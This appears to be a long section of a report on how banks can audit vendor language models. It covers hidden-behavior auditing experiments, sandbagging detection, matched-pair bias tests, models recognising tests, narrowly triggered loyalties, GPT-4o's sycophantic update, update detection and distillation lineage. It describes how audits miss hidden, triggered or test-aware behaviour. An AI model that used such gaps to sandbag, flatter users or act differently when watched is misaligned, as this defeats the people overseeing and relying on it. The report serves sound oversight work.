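The best tools did not need white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and internal activity. They worked because a second model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Petri's records lowered the overall detection rate but helped the agent spot undue agreement with users, a behavior that matters to a bank. The agent spotted it in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for chat alone.

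The "black-box" setting in this experiment still assumes more access than many banks have. The three best tools need control over the exact format of the input. A bank that runs downloaded weights has that control, and a bank that calls a model over a network may have some of it. A bank that bought the summarizing tool as finished software can only submit files to it.

The agent's success also varied with how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. With models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession, it succeeded 22.2 percent of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The summarizing tool is nearer the harder group because it also learned from another model's examples,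 although nobody trained it to hide anything.

White-box tools were most useful on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, in one set of tests, white-box tools did better than plain questioning but worse than some clever prompts. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, which leaves no trace of it in the model's internal activity for the tester to read. A bank that pays extra for access to a model's weights should therefore still expect to need good questions.

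Even good test questions can miss a model that has learned to look ordinary. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had testers at the UK AI Security Institute look for models that deliberately performed below their ability. The testers could not reliably distinguish them from harmless models. Training a suspected model on a correct example brought out its full ability, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. The technique is suited to finding hidden skills and seems unlikely to expose a slant in tone.

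All these researchers planted the behavior they were looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. A slant that a vendor's model picked up by accident would probably also be weaker, so a bank in the same position with the same tools would probably succeed less often.

### Matched pairs in lending

Testing works much better when the tester can name the suspected behavior. Anthropic built another agent to write tests for a behavior a researcher specified, and in 88 percent of runs its tests correctly separated models with the behavior from models without it. Banks have long dealt with one such suspicion, that a lender treats similar applicants differently because of race or sex. The standard test uses a matched pair, two files that are identical except for the detail in question.

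*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) is by two Bank of England researchers and gives their own views, not the Bank's. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to test language models for racial bias. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, location and loan, but one applicant had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.13 percent of the first group and 27.27 percent of the second. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, favoring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. If either name were equally likely to be favored, a split at least that uneven would occur about 83 percent of the time. Models from the Qwen and Llama families also showed no bias in their decisions.

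Newer models gave similar results in a larger study. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They submitted each of 12 credit files under 40 names that suggested different races and sexes, and did the same with job applications and emergency medical cases. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In hiring, for example, Black applicants' ratings averaged 0.047 points higher than White applicants', and their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower.

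A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. To check their test, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the medical rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but could not distinguish the smaller result from zero. Their lending rankings were also too imprecise to rule out gaps of the size that an earlier study had reported in another field. The bank could check its reviewers in a similar way by altering 20 summaries by hand to make irregular income sound worse, mixing them with 180 unaltered ones, and counting how many of the altered summaries the reviewers catch. If they catch only 6, a report from the same reviewers that they found no problems would be weak evidence that there are none.

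Models placed the first-listed applicant slightly higher, and the effect was at least comparable to the largest racial difference in the same test. A validator who always listed the single-salary applicant first could mistake this order effect for a preference for steady jobs.

Older models did worse in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), where they recommended an interest rate. With a short description of the applicant, three open models of the Llama 3.1 and Mistral generation showed racial gaps at least as large as the 13.1 basis points that the paper cites from earlier research on mortgages. The gaps were generally smaller when the application contained more detail. Some of the difference from the newer studies may reflect progress, but an interest rate can also reveal a gap too small to turn an approval into a denial, so a bank should test the kind of output it will use.

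Equal decisions can also hide bias in an earlier step. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, tested models on a mortgage officer's work and found systematic bias in how the models judged whether applicants with non-English names were foreign. A bank that looked only at the approval rate might not notice that its tool asked some citizens for immigration papers.

### Complaints and investment advice

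The summarizing tool also handles complaints, and people write complaints in very different ways. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite each of a set of US consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, social status and place of residence. The rewrites were supposed to keep every fact. Three AI systems, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, then decided whether each complaint deserved money, some other remedy or nothing.

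Writers who sounded older, college-educated or better off received slightly more generous remedies. On the 1,000 complaints Priest reserved for the final test, the rate of monetary remedies differed between groups by at most 0.5 percentage points. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money in 2.6 to 6.3 percent of cases. At a bank with 10,000 complaints a year, a half-point gap between two groups of equal size would mean 25 fewer payments to the less favored group. Chance differences in wording could change the decision in 260 to 630 cases.

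Most of that instability was close to random and did not favor a group, so a standard fairness test would pass it even though a customer could miss a refund because of her phrasing. Priest recommends that auditors report group gaps and individual instability separately. Some rewrites changed the facts. Two outside models flagged 3.3 and 11.7 percent of the rewrites as materially different, but the instability remained among those that neither had flagged. All three systems still responded at least 49 times as strongly to relevant facts as to style.

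Priest tried a remedy similar to the summarizing tool, in which a model first rewrote every complaint in the same plain style. This reduced the gaps for education and social status in GPT-4o-mini's decisions by about 90 percent, but it reversed two gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more stable. A bank that puts a summarizer in front of a decision model should therefore test the two together.

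For investment advice, the equivalent of a matched pair is a fixed stock with the evidence reversed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equal amounts of invented evidence for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks. Each model decided ten times per stock, and its preference score was

|buy decisions − sell decisions| / 10.

Average scores by industry ranged from 0.34 to 0.48 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.75 to 0.96 for Llama 4 Scout. A model that chose at random would average about 0.25, so only the amount above 0.25 suggests a real leaning. The formula also ignores direction, so a high score shows a firm leaning on a stock but could come from ten decisions to sell.

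The researchers then strengthened the evidence against each model's preference. Nearly every decision changed when they gave only opposing evidence, but far fewer did when some supporting evidence remained, even though the opposing items outnumbered the supporting ones. In a related test of investment styles, the opposing evidence predicted a price move of 15 percent and the supporting evidence one of 5 percent, yet most models changed their decision less than 60 percent of the time. These are 2025 models, and Lee and colleagues note that a model that reasons step by step could add up the percentages. A bank can still repeat the test with its own products to learn whether an advice tool favors one of them against the evidence.

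None of these tests depends on where the behavior came from, but the bank has to know which detail to vary.

### How many tests a rare behavior takes

Suppose that the validator has no particular suspicion and simply reads a random sample of summaries. If a behavior occurs at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, this must fall to 0.05, so

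*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The table assumes that a reviewer needs five minutes to compare a summary with its file.

| Rate of the behavior | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Reviewer's time | Expected cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours | 100 |

A reviewer would need less than a week to test for a behavior that occurs in 1 percent of calls, but more than a year of full-time work to test for one that occurs in 0.01 percent. If the bank stopped after 3,000 tests, the probability of missing the rarer behavior would be 0.9999^3,000, or about 74 percent. At a million calls a year, that behavior would appear about 100 times a year.

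If a behavior doesn't appear in *n* tests, the bank can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 such tests, the bank can say that the behavior probably occurs less than once in a thousand uses, but not that it never occurs.

Even this assumes that the reviewer recognizes every case. If she notices only half of them, detecting a 1 percent behavior takes 598 tests instead of 299. The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred versions of one complaint about a lost card reveal very little about mortgages. And the sample must resemble the tool's real work, because *p* is the rate among the inputs in the test. If the behavior appears mostly in long files and the validator chose short ones to save time, the formula gives a result for short files rather than for the tool's real work.

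A bank could have a second model compare every summary with its file after the tool goes live. If this checker caught half of the 100 bad summaries in a million and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, staff would receive about 10,050 flags, of which about one in 200 would be correct. Reading the flagged summaries would take 840 hours, a third of the time the large random sample requires, and would find about 50 bad summaries, while the sample would probably find three. But a checker that learned from the same teacher might classify the slanted summaries as normal.

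### Triggers that never appear in the test

The sample-size formula does not work when no test input contains the cue that triggers the behavior. The rate of triggered behavior in a test is *q* × *r*, where *q* is the share of test inputs that contain the cue and *r* is the share of those inputs that set off the behavior. If the cue is a broker's name and no test complaint mentions him, *q* is zero. The chance of missing the behavior is then (1 − 0)^*n*, which equals 1 no matter how many tests the bank runs.

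Testing can miss the cue even without bad luck in the sampling. A bank might test on last year's complaints and only start dealing with the broker whose name is the cue in March. It could do better by choosing inputs deliberately. If the bank works with 400 brokers, it could insert each name into five complaints and run 2,000 tests. This guarantees that the broker's name appears, while a random sample of the same size could easily miss it. It still would not help if the cue were a date, a turn of phrase or a combination of two products.

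Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that fixed black-box tests failed to expose models that secretly favored one politician unless the testers knew which politician it was.

Some cues are easier to extract. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, one behavior was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, but when it made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this lead, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts with one model and 14 of 16 with another. A vendor that controls the input format could run this test on the summarizing tool's small model, and a bank could ask it to.

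### Tests that a model recognizes

Many models can tell a test from real use, but the arithmetic so far has assumed that a model behaves the same way in both. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent. Within each commercial family the newest model did best, so later releases may well do better.

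Matched pairs are especially easy for models to recognize as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran placed four identical files under different names side by side, the models ranked all the applicants equally every time. When the models were asked afterwards what such requests were for, 89 percent of their answers described tests of fairness or bias. The side-by-side comparison therefore revealed nothing about how the models rank applicants in practice. The equal ranks are not evidence of a hidden preference either, because the models also gave equal ranks to files that differed only in a hobby. When the files also differed in quality, the models' responses mentioned unprompted that the request was a test only 2 percent of the time.

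A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognizes when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of a bank's 3,000 tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the other 300 tests then provide evidence, and the lowest rate of bad behavior the bank can rule out rises from about 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. If the model recognized every test, the bank would have no evidence about how it behaves in real use.

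It is less clear whether models change their behavior in this way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it studied distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity, but this distinction need not affect what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. Knecht and colleagues found that models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, but an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because it appeared to recognize the tests.

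For the kind of slant that worries a bank, the danger that a model will behave differently when it recognizes a test is probably modest. If a tool has learned to call irregular income "a concern", there is no obvious reason that would change during a test. The danger could be greater for racial bias, because developers train their models on racial fairness, and a model may have learned to be careful whenever race comes up. A test is hardest to recognize when it looks like ordinary work, with files sent one at a time through the normal system and no mention of a test.

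Banks have an advantage in making tests realistic because they own real files. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor instructions, tools and code from real use. Its conversations then passed as real 32.8 percent of the time, up from 4.6 percent. The models' rate of cheating on the programming tasks did not change significantly, which is some evidence that the unrealistic tests had not been badly misleading about that behavior. A bank should still use old complaints, with customers' details changed, rather than ones invented by a language model.

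### Where these tests fit in validation

None of these methods needs a new branch of model risk management. A matched pair, for example, is a form of sensitivity analysis.

| Method | Part of validation | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Conceptual soundness; monitoring if the bank repeats them | A slant that the tester can name | Any detail that the tester did not vary |
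| Open-ended questioning by people or an AI agent | Conceptual soundness | Strong behavior that appears often | Subtle or narrowly triggered behavior |
| Inspection of weights or training data | Conceptual soundness | Leads for further tests | Behavior that leaves no readable sign |
| Comparing a random sample with the original files | Outcomes analysis | Common omissions and errors | Behavior rarer than about 3/*n* |
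| Automatic checks of all live output | Monitoring | Rare cases in the bank's actual work | Faults that the checker shares |

Outcomes analysis is difficult for summaries because staff usually have only the original file to compare them with. Complaints are a partial exception. If the tool's summary led staff to mark a complaint as minor and the customer later won compensation from an ombudsman, the bank can count that as an outcome, though it may take a year to collect enough of these cases.

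Matched-pair tests cannot replace this comparison because they show only whether the tool treats two files alike. For example, a tool that omitted every applicant's savings would still pass a matched-pair test on race.

### Whether an unseen trait matters

A risk manager could fairly object that much of this effort is unnecessary. Materiality depends on how the bank uses a model, and the bank validates that use, not everything the model might do elsewhere. A hidden tendency to favor dolphins or give bad chess advice causes the bank no loss if it never affects the summaries the tool writes. Searching for such traits also takes staff time away from checking whether the tool leaves out account numbers.

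This argument is right about most traits, and it gives the validator a sensible way to limit the search. A bank should start with behavior that could change a decision about a customer. But the bank doesn't know that a trait will never appear, only that it has not appeared in a limited sample, under present conditions, at one institution.

The sample matters because rare cases can do concentrated harm. A hundred bad summaries in a million would be a trivial error rate if they came from evenly spread typing mistakes. But if all hundred involved customers of one dishonest broker, the tool would have hidden a pattern that complaints staff are employed to find. The same hundred errors would matter little in a tool that drafts internal newsletters.

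A clean test result applies only to the instructions and model version that the bank tested. In the mortgage experiment, Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma's internal activity still carried a strong signal of the applicant's apparent race, although its decisions were even across races. When they amplified this signal at certain points inside the model, nearly all the approvals they tested for White applicants became denials. No bank would do that to its own model, but they also found that revised instructions which never asked for racial bias, and a very small amount of further training, could make the decisions unequal. They searched for those changes deliberately, so the result does not show how often an ordinary revision would have the same effect. Still, if the vendor rewrites its instructions to "favor well-established applicants", for example, the validator should run the pairs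 again.

The last difficulty is that when many banks use the same model, each may see too few cases to recognize a shared flaw. Suppose that 50 banks each send 20,000 complaints a year through the summarizing tool, that it badly distorts one in 10,000, and that the distorted complaints all name the same broker. Each bank would expect two such cases a year, and about one bank in seven would have none. Two odd summaries look like ordinary mistakes, so every bank could reasonably conclude that the problem is immaterial. Together the banks would have about 100 cases, and anyone who could compare them might notice that they all involved the same broker.

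## Detecting vendor updates and tracing a model's lineage

A vendor can replace a model at any time after a bank has tested it, so the bank needs to notice when a model changes. It may also want to know which earlier models shaped the new one. Outsiders can now detect many changes for less than a dollar, but identifying a model's teacher is much harder.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of a bad update comes from OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

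The update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the developer scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

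The update did well on OpenAI's standard behavior tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so there was no score to support their impression. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

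OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A bank that ran its monitoring tests on the first of each month would have missed the episode. In less than a week, an employee using ChatGPT could have used the old version, the update, the update with new instructions, and the old version again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The case supports the British supervisors' concern about small changes that add up.

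OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on ideal answers written by people "or existing models", so a routine update can also bring in another model's habits. Nothing in its account suggests that GPT-4o acquired its sycophancy from another model.

### How an outsider detects a change

The simplest way to detect a vendor update is to send the model the same questions every month and grade the answers. An early example is a 2023 study of how ChatGPT's behavior changed over time. This method works for questions with a right answer, but it can miss an update that changes the model's tone without changing its accuracy.

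Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself, using what statisticians call a two-sample test. A bank could apply it as follows:

1. When the bank approves a model, it sends 25 prompts ten times each and saves the 250 answers.
2. Later it sends the same prompts again and collects 250 new answers.
3. A program compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same character.
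4. The program calculates *D*, which is the average count for two old answers, plus the average for two new answers, minus twice the average for an old and a new one.
5. It then shuffles the old and new answers together, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates *D*, repeating this 1,000 times.

Suppose two old answers match in 30 positions on average, two new answers also match in 30, and an old and a new answer match in 24. Then *D* is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24, or 12. If the model had not changed, an old and a new answer would also match in about 30 positions, and *D* would be close to zero.

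The null hypothesis is that the old and new answers come from the same distribution. If the real *D* is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the bank rejects this hypothesis and concludes that something changed. The rule gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed, so a bank that tested weekly would get two or three false alarms a year. With a 1 percent threshold it would get about one every two years but miss more real changes.

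A test's power is the chance that it detects a real change. With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' best test had a median power of 77.4 percent against watermarked models and models with compressed weights, which are cheaper to run. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. A bank can therefore detect fine-tuning without knowing its subject. When one model was replaced with another, the test detected the change every time, except for some pairs of Llama models, where it did so about three times in four.

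The most expensive audit cost 93 cents, or about $48 a year if a bank ran it weekly, and staff don't have to read the answers. But the audit shows only that the answers differ, not whether they are worse. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the change in accuracy. The audit would flag a vendor that started putting a heading on every summary just as it would flag one that changed the teacher model.

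The method also needs a reference for comparison. For an open model, a bank can use the weights the developer published. For a closed model, the bank has only the model's answers that it saved before the change, so it should collect them on the day it approves the model.

### Changes in models already in service

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (network addresses where customers call a model) through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the weights Meta had released, and 11 differed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Amazon Bedrock's failed several. Some endpoints differed from Meta's version about as much as an entirely different model did.

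Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the output, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. The researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publication. The audit is too old to show how these companies perform today, but it does show that two hosts may sell different versions of a model under the same name. A bank that validates a model on one host should therefore not assume that the results apply to another.

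*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks for changes on 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and its probability. The researchers identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints but could not confirm them, because the providers do not publish a record of every change. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

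This method costs an estimated 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But it needs token probabilities, which only a fraction of public endpoints provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's text output and costs one-thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable.

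Border inputs are useful because of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among tokens. If one token's raw score exceeds another's by *d*, the model picks it over the other with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that a prompt leaves the model exactly divided between "urgent" and "routine", and an update raises the score for "urgent" by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "urgent" rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, which would be very hard to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88 percent, and a few dozen answers would reveal it. A bank that calls a model over a network may be able to set the temperature, but a bank that buys finished software usually cannot.

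A provider might also send only some requests to a different model, such as a cheaper one at busy times. If 10 of 200 answers come from the second model, the average for the batch may barely move. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore examines individual answers. It measures how improbable each answer is under the model that the provider claims to use, adjusts for settings that shift the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still very improbable. Without this adjustment, the test would wrongly flag many honest providers for substitution, because they also alter a model's output through their own temperature settings or default system prompts.

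### What a pinned version leaves open

A pinned version is a named release that the vendor promises not to change until it is retired. Vendors often also offer the same model under a general name that points to the newest release. Pinning a version lets a bank validate the next release before using it, instead of receiving every update through the general name on the day it arrives.

Pinning a model version postpones a change but does not prevent it. Suppose a bank approves a version in March and the developer retires it the following January. If validation takes three months, the bank has to start work on the successor by October. Once the old version is retired, the bank can no longer query it for comparison, so it should run its test files through both versions while both are available and keep the answers.

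A promise to keep a model fixed usually concerns its weights. Several other things also affect what a customer reads:

| What can change | Example | How a bank might notice |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor adds "be brief and positive" | A two-sample test; a contract that requires notice |
| Safety filter | A new filter blocks complaints that mention suicide | Counts of refused or empty summaries |
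| Serving software | The host compresses the weights to save money | A two-sample test against the published weights |
| Generation settings | The host lowers the temperature | Less variety in repeated answers |
| Surrounding software | The product cuts long files after 50 pages | Test files with an important fact on the last page |

OpenAI's Sunday-night fix illustrates the first row, because a new system prompt changed GPT-4o's behavior before the company replaced the model. The 2024 audit illustrates the third, since compression is one likely reason that endpoints with the same published weights gave different answers. A contract that promises notice of "model changes" might not cover either change.

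A bank that runs downloaded weights has the most control over changes to the model. It can calculate a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anything in the file does, and confirm every morning that the weights are the ones it approved. It also controls the system prompt and the serving software, so changes to them go through its own approval process. A bank that accesses a model over a network has no comparable way to check the weights.

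### Descent by weights

Once a bank knows that a model has changed, it may want to know which model the new one was built from. If the vendor started from another model's weights and the tester has both sets, comparing them can give strong evidence. Fine-tuning, especially with LoRA, usually leaves the weights close to their starting values, while models trained separately from different random starting values don't match this closely.

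*TokenPrint* (2026) describes several methods for tracing a model's lineage. One traces models back to their random starting values, and another compares their internal activity on the same inputs. These methods could also show whether a teacher and a student share a base model, which is the main condition for hidden transfer. But they need access to the weights, so most banks could not use them on a vendor's product.

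A tester with black-box access has to infer lineage from how similar the models' answers are. *Stemma* (2026) reduces each model's answers to a limited set of choices and checks whether two models divide the inputs in the same way. For example, a tester might ask both to classify 100 borderline complaints as urgent or routine. Related models may give different reasons but still label the same complaints as urgent. In its experiments, *Stemma* separated related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods did, across several kinds of adaptation.

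*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that methods based on similar outputs are not always reliable. Gao and colleagues found that models in the same family generally wrote more alike than models of the same size, but some generations of GPT were not close to each other. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some methods choose the most similar model from a list of candidates, so they will name the wrong model if the true ancestor is not on the list. It also points out that the usual decision rules give no guaranteed error rate, which a validator would need before relying on the result in a dispute with a vendor.

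### Finding the teacher

Distillation is harder to establish than inheritance of weights because the student may share no weights with its teacher, and many other influences can make their writing similar. Two models may use the same phrase because one learned from the other, both learned from a third, or both were trained on text from the same websites.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method for picking out a student model's teacher from a set of candidates, using only the student's weights. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) describes a method for testers who can use neither model's weights. The tester trains a substitute to imitate each model, then compares the inner workings of the two substitutes. Training and comparing substitutes takes much more work than sending a few prompts, and the evidence is indirect.

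The most promising result for a bank comes from *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), whose method compares a model with an earlier version of itself to identify the teacher model it learned from. The method was nearly perfectly accurate, both in controlled experiments and with real models. The paper reports that it is quite difficult to tell whether a model learned from a teacher by examining the finished model alone.

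A simplified example shows why the earlier version helps. Suppose a new model uses the word "notably" in 6 of every 100 summaries. Teacher A uses it in 10 and teacher B in 3, so the new model looks slightly closer to B. But if the previous version used the word in 4, the update moved the model toward A and away from B. A real test would combine many such differences.

The real-world results may have no single right answer, because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. If teacher A learned from teacher B, a student of A could inherit B's behavior indirectly, and a bank would have reason to care about both teachers.

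A teacher's developer can make detection easier by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that a program can recognize. Students trained on the teacher's text pick up traces of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested 1,200 distilled models built on 24 designs from six families. Its method identified 45 percent of the students, compared with 1.3 percent for an earlier method, at a setting that would wrongly flag at most one unrelated model in 1,000. In a separate experiment with four teachers, it identified 96 to 100 percent, but at a looser setting that allows one false match in 20.

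That difference matters if a bank screens many products. Suppose 10 of 200 vendor models learned from a certain teacher. At the looser setting, the bank would find nearly all 10 but also flag 9 or 10 of the 190 that did not, so about half of the flagged models would be false positives. At the stricter setting, it would probably flag none of the 190 but find only 4 or 5 of the 10, so a negative result would be weak evidence that a particular product had not learned from the teacher. The method also works only if the teacher's developer used a watermark, which a bank cannot control.

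*TokenPrint* measures how similar many models are to one another, using 250 runs of each, and treats the result as a source of hypotheses for closer tests. A validator could similarly use output evidence as a reason to ask the vendor a specific question.

### Lineage that developers dispute

A vendor can answer a question about a model's lineage honestly and still be wrong, because it may not know how its supplier trained the model. In 2026 several American developers and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

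In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of the DeepSeek requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so Claude could have influenced a model by scoring its answers as well as by writing training examples.

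Anthropic did not test the finished models to make these attributions, but relied on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Only the company that received the requests has such records. They are good evidence of who collected the text, but weaker evidence of which released model learned from it. Anthropic also competes with these firms and argued for export controls against China in the same post.

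In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, in a letter seen by Reuters. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

In July the dispute turned to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. According to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, and joked that training a leading model in that time would be a world record. This is a reasonable reply about Fable, but it does not address the earlier Claude models covered in Anthropic's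 February post. Outside researchers also said the K3 claim lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By September 30, OpenAI was alleging that people working for Moonshot were behind the core of a campaign to extract its models' reasoning. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution.

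Earlier that month, three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Anthropic partly agrees on the second point. Its own post describes distillation as a legitimate method that leading developers routinely apply to their own models.

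A bank needs to recognize that a developer accused of breaking another company's terms has a strong reason not to list that company's model in its documents. The bank does not need to decide whether the accusation is true. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory names the American models each firm allegedly targeted, so a validator could use the advisory as a list of possible teacher models.

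The uncertainty also applies to products that banks buy from companies nobody has accused. The American coding company Cursor built Composer 2, a model it released in March 2026, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. A bank whose programmers used Composer 2 could trace it to Cursor and then to Moonshot. If Moonshot had trained K2.5 on text from Claude, the bank would also be using a model with some of Claude's behavior. The public evidence does not show whether Moonshot did so, and Cursor may have been no better able than the bank to find out.

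### When the vendor swaps the summarizing tool's teacher

Suppose the vendor of the summarizing tool replaces its small model with another of similar size, fine-tuned on summaries from a different teacher. The old and new versions each make serious errors on 30 of the bank's 500 test files, so both are 94 percent accurate. The old version's errors mostly involve making irregular income sound worse than it is, while the new version's mostly involve leaving out a customer's previous complaints. The vendor describes the release as "performance improvements" and does not mention the teacher.

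| Check | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under the contract | Depends on the wording | The vendor may consider the release routine |
| Accuracy on the 500 files | No alarm | Both versions make 30 errors |
| Share of complaints that staff mark urgent | No alarm | Some first complaints now sound worse, which offsets the repeat complaints that sound milder |
| Two-sample test on saved summaries | Alarm | The new version phrases things differently |
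| Matched pairs on irregular income | The gap shrinks | The new teacher does not share the old one's slant |
| Matched pairs on repeat complaints | No alarm | The bank never wrote this test |
| Lineage test on the summaries | Probably inconclusive | The bank does not have the new model's earlier version or a list of likely teachers |

The two-sample test is the only automatic check that gives a clear alarm. The bank can run it even on finished software by submitting the same 25 old files ten times each. If the tool always writes the same summary for the same file, the bank does not need statistics, because any changed word means something in the product has changed.

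A sudden improvement, such as the smaller income gap in the matched pairs, is also a reason to ask the vendor what it did, because a long-standing slant seldom disappears by itself. A bank that looks only for worse results would miss this clue.

Reviewers could find the new fault if they recorded the type of each error as well as the total number of errors. In a monthly sample of 200 summaries, they would expect about 12 serious errors from either version. If 9 of the 12 used to concern income and 9 now concern missing complaint histories, the total is the same, but reviewers would easily see the change in error type.

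The bank can also compare which files the two versions got wrong. If the errors were unrelated, the two sets of 30 would have about two files in common, since 30 × 30 / 500 is 1.8. Suppose an earlier minor update shared 24 of its 30 errors with the version before it, and the new release shares only 4. This suggests that the vendor replaced something important. It doesn't prove the vendor used a new teacher, because a different small model or new instructions could have the same effect. Some files are also hard for any model, so even unrelated models can share some errors.

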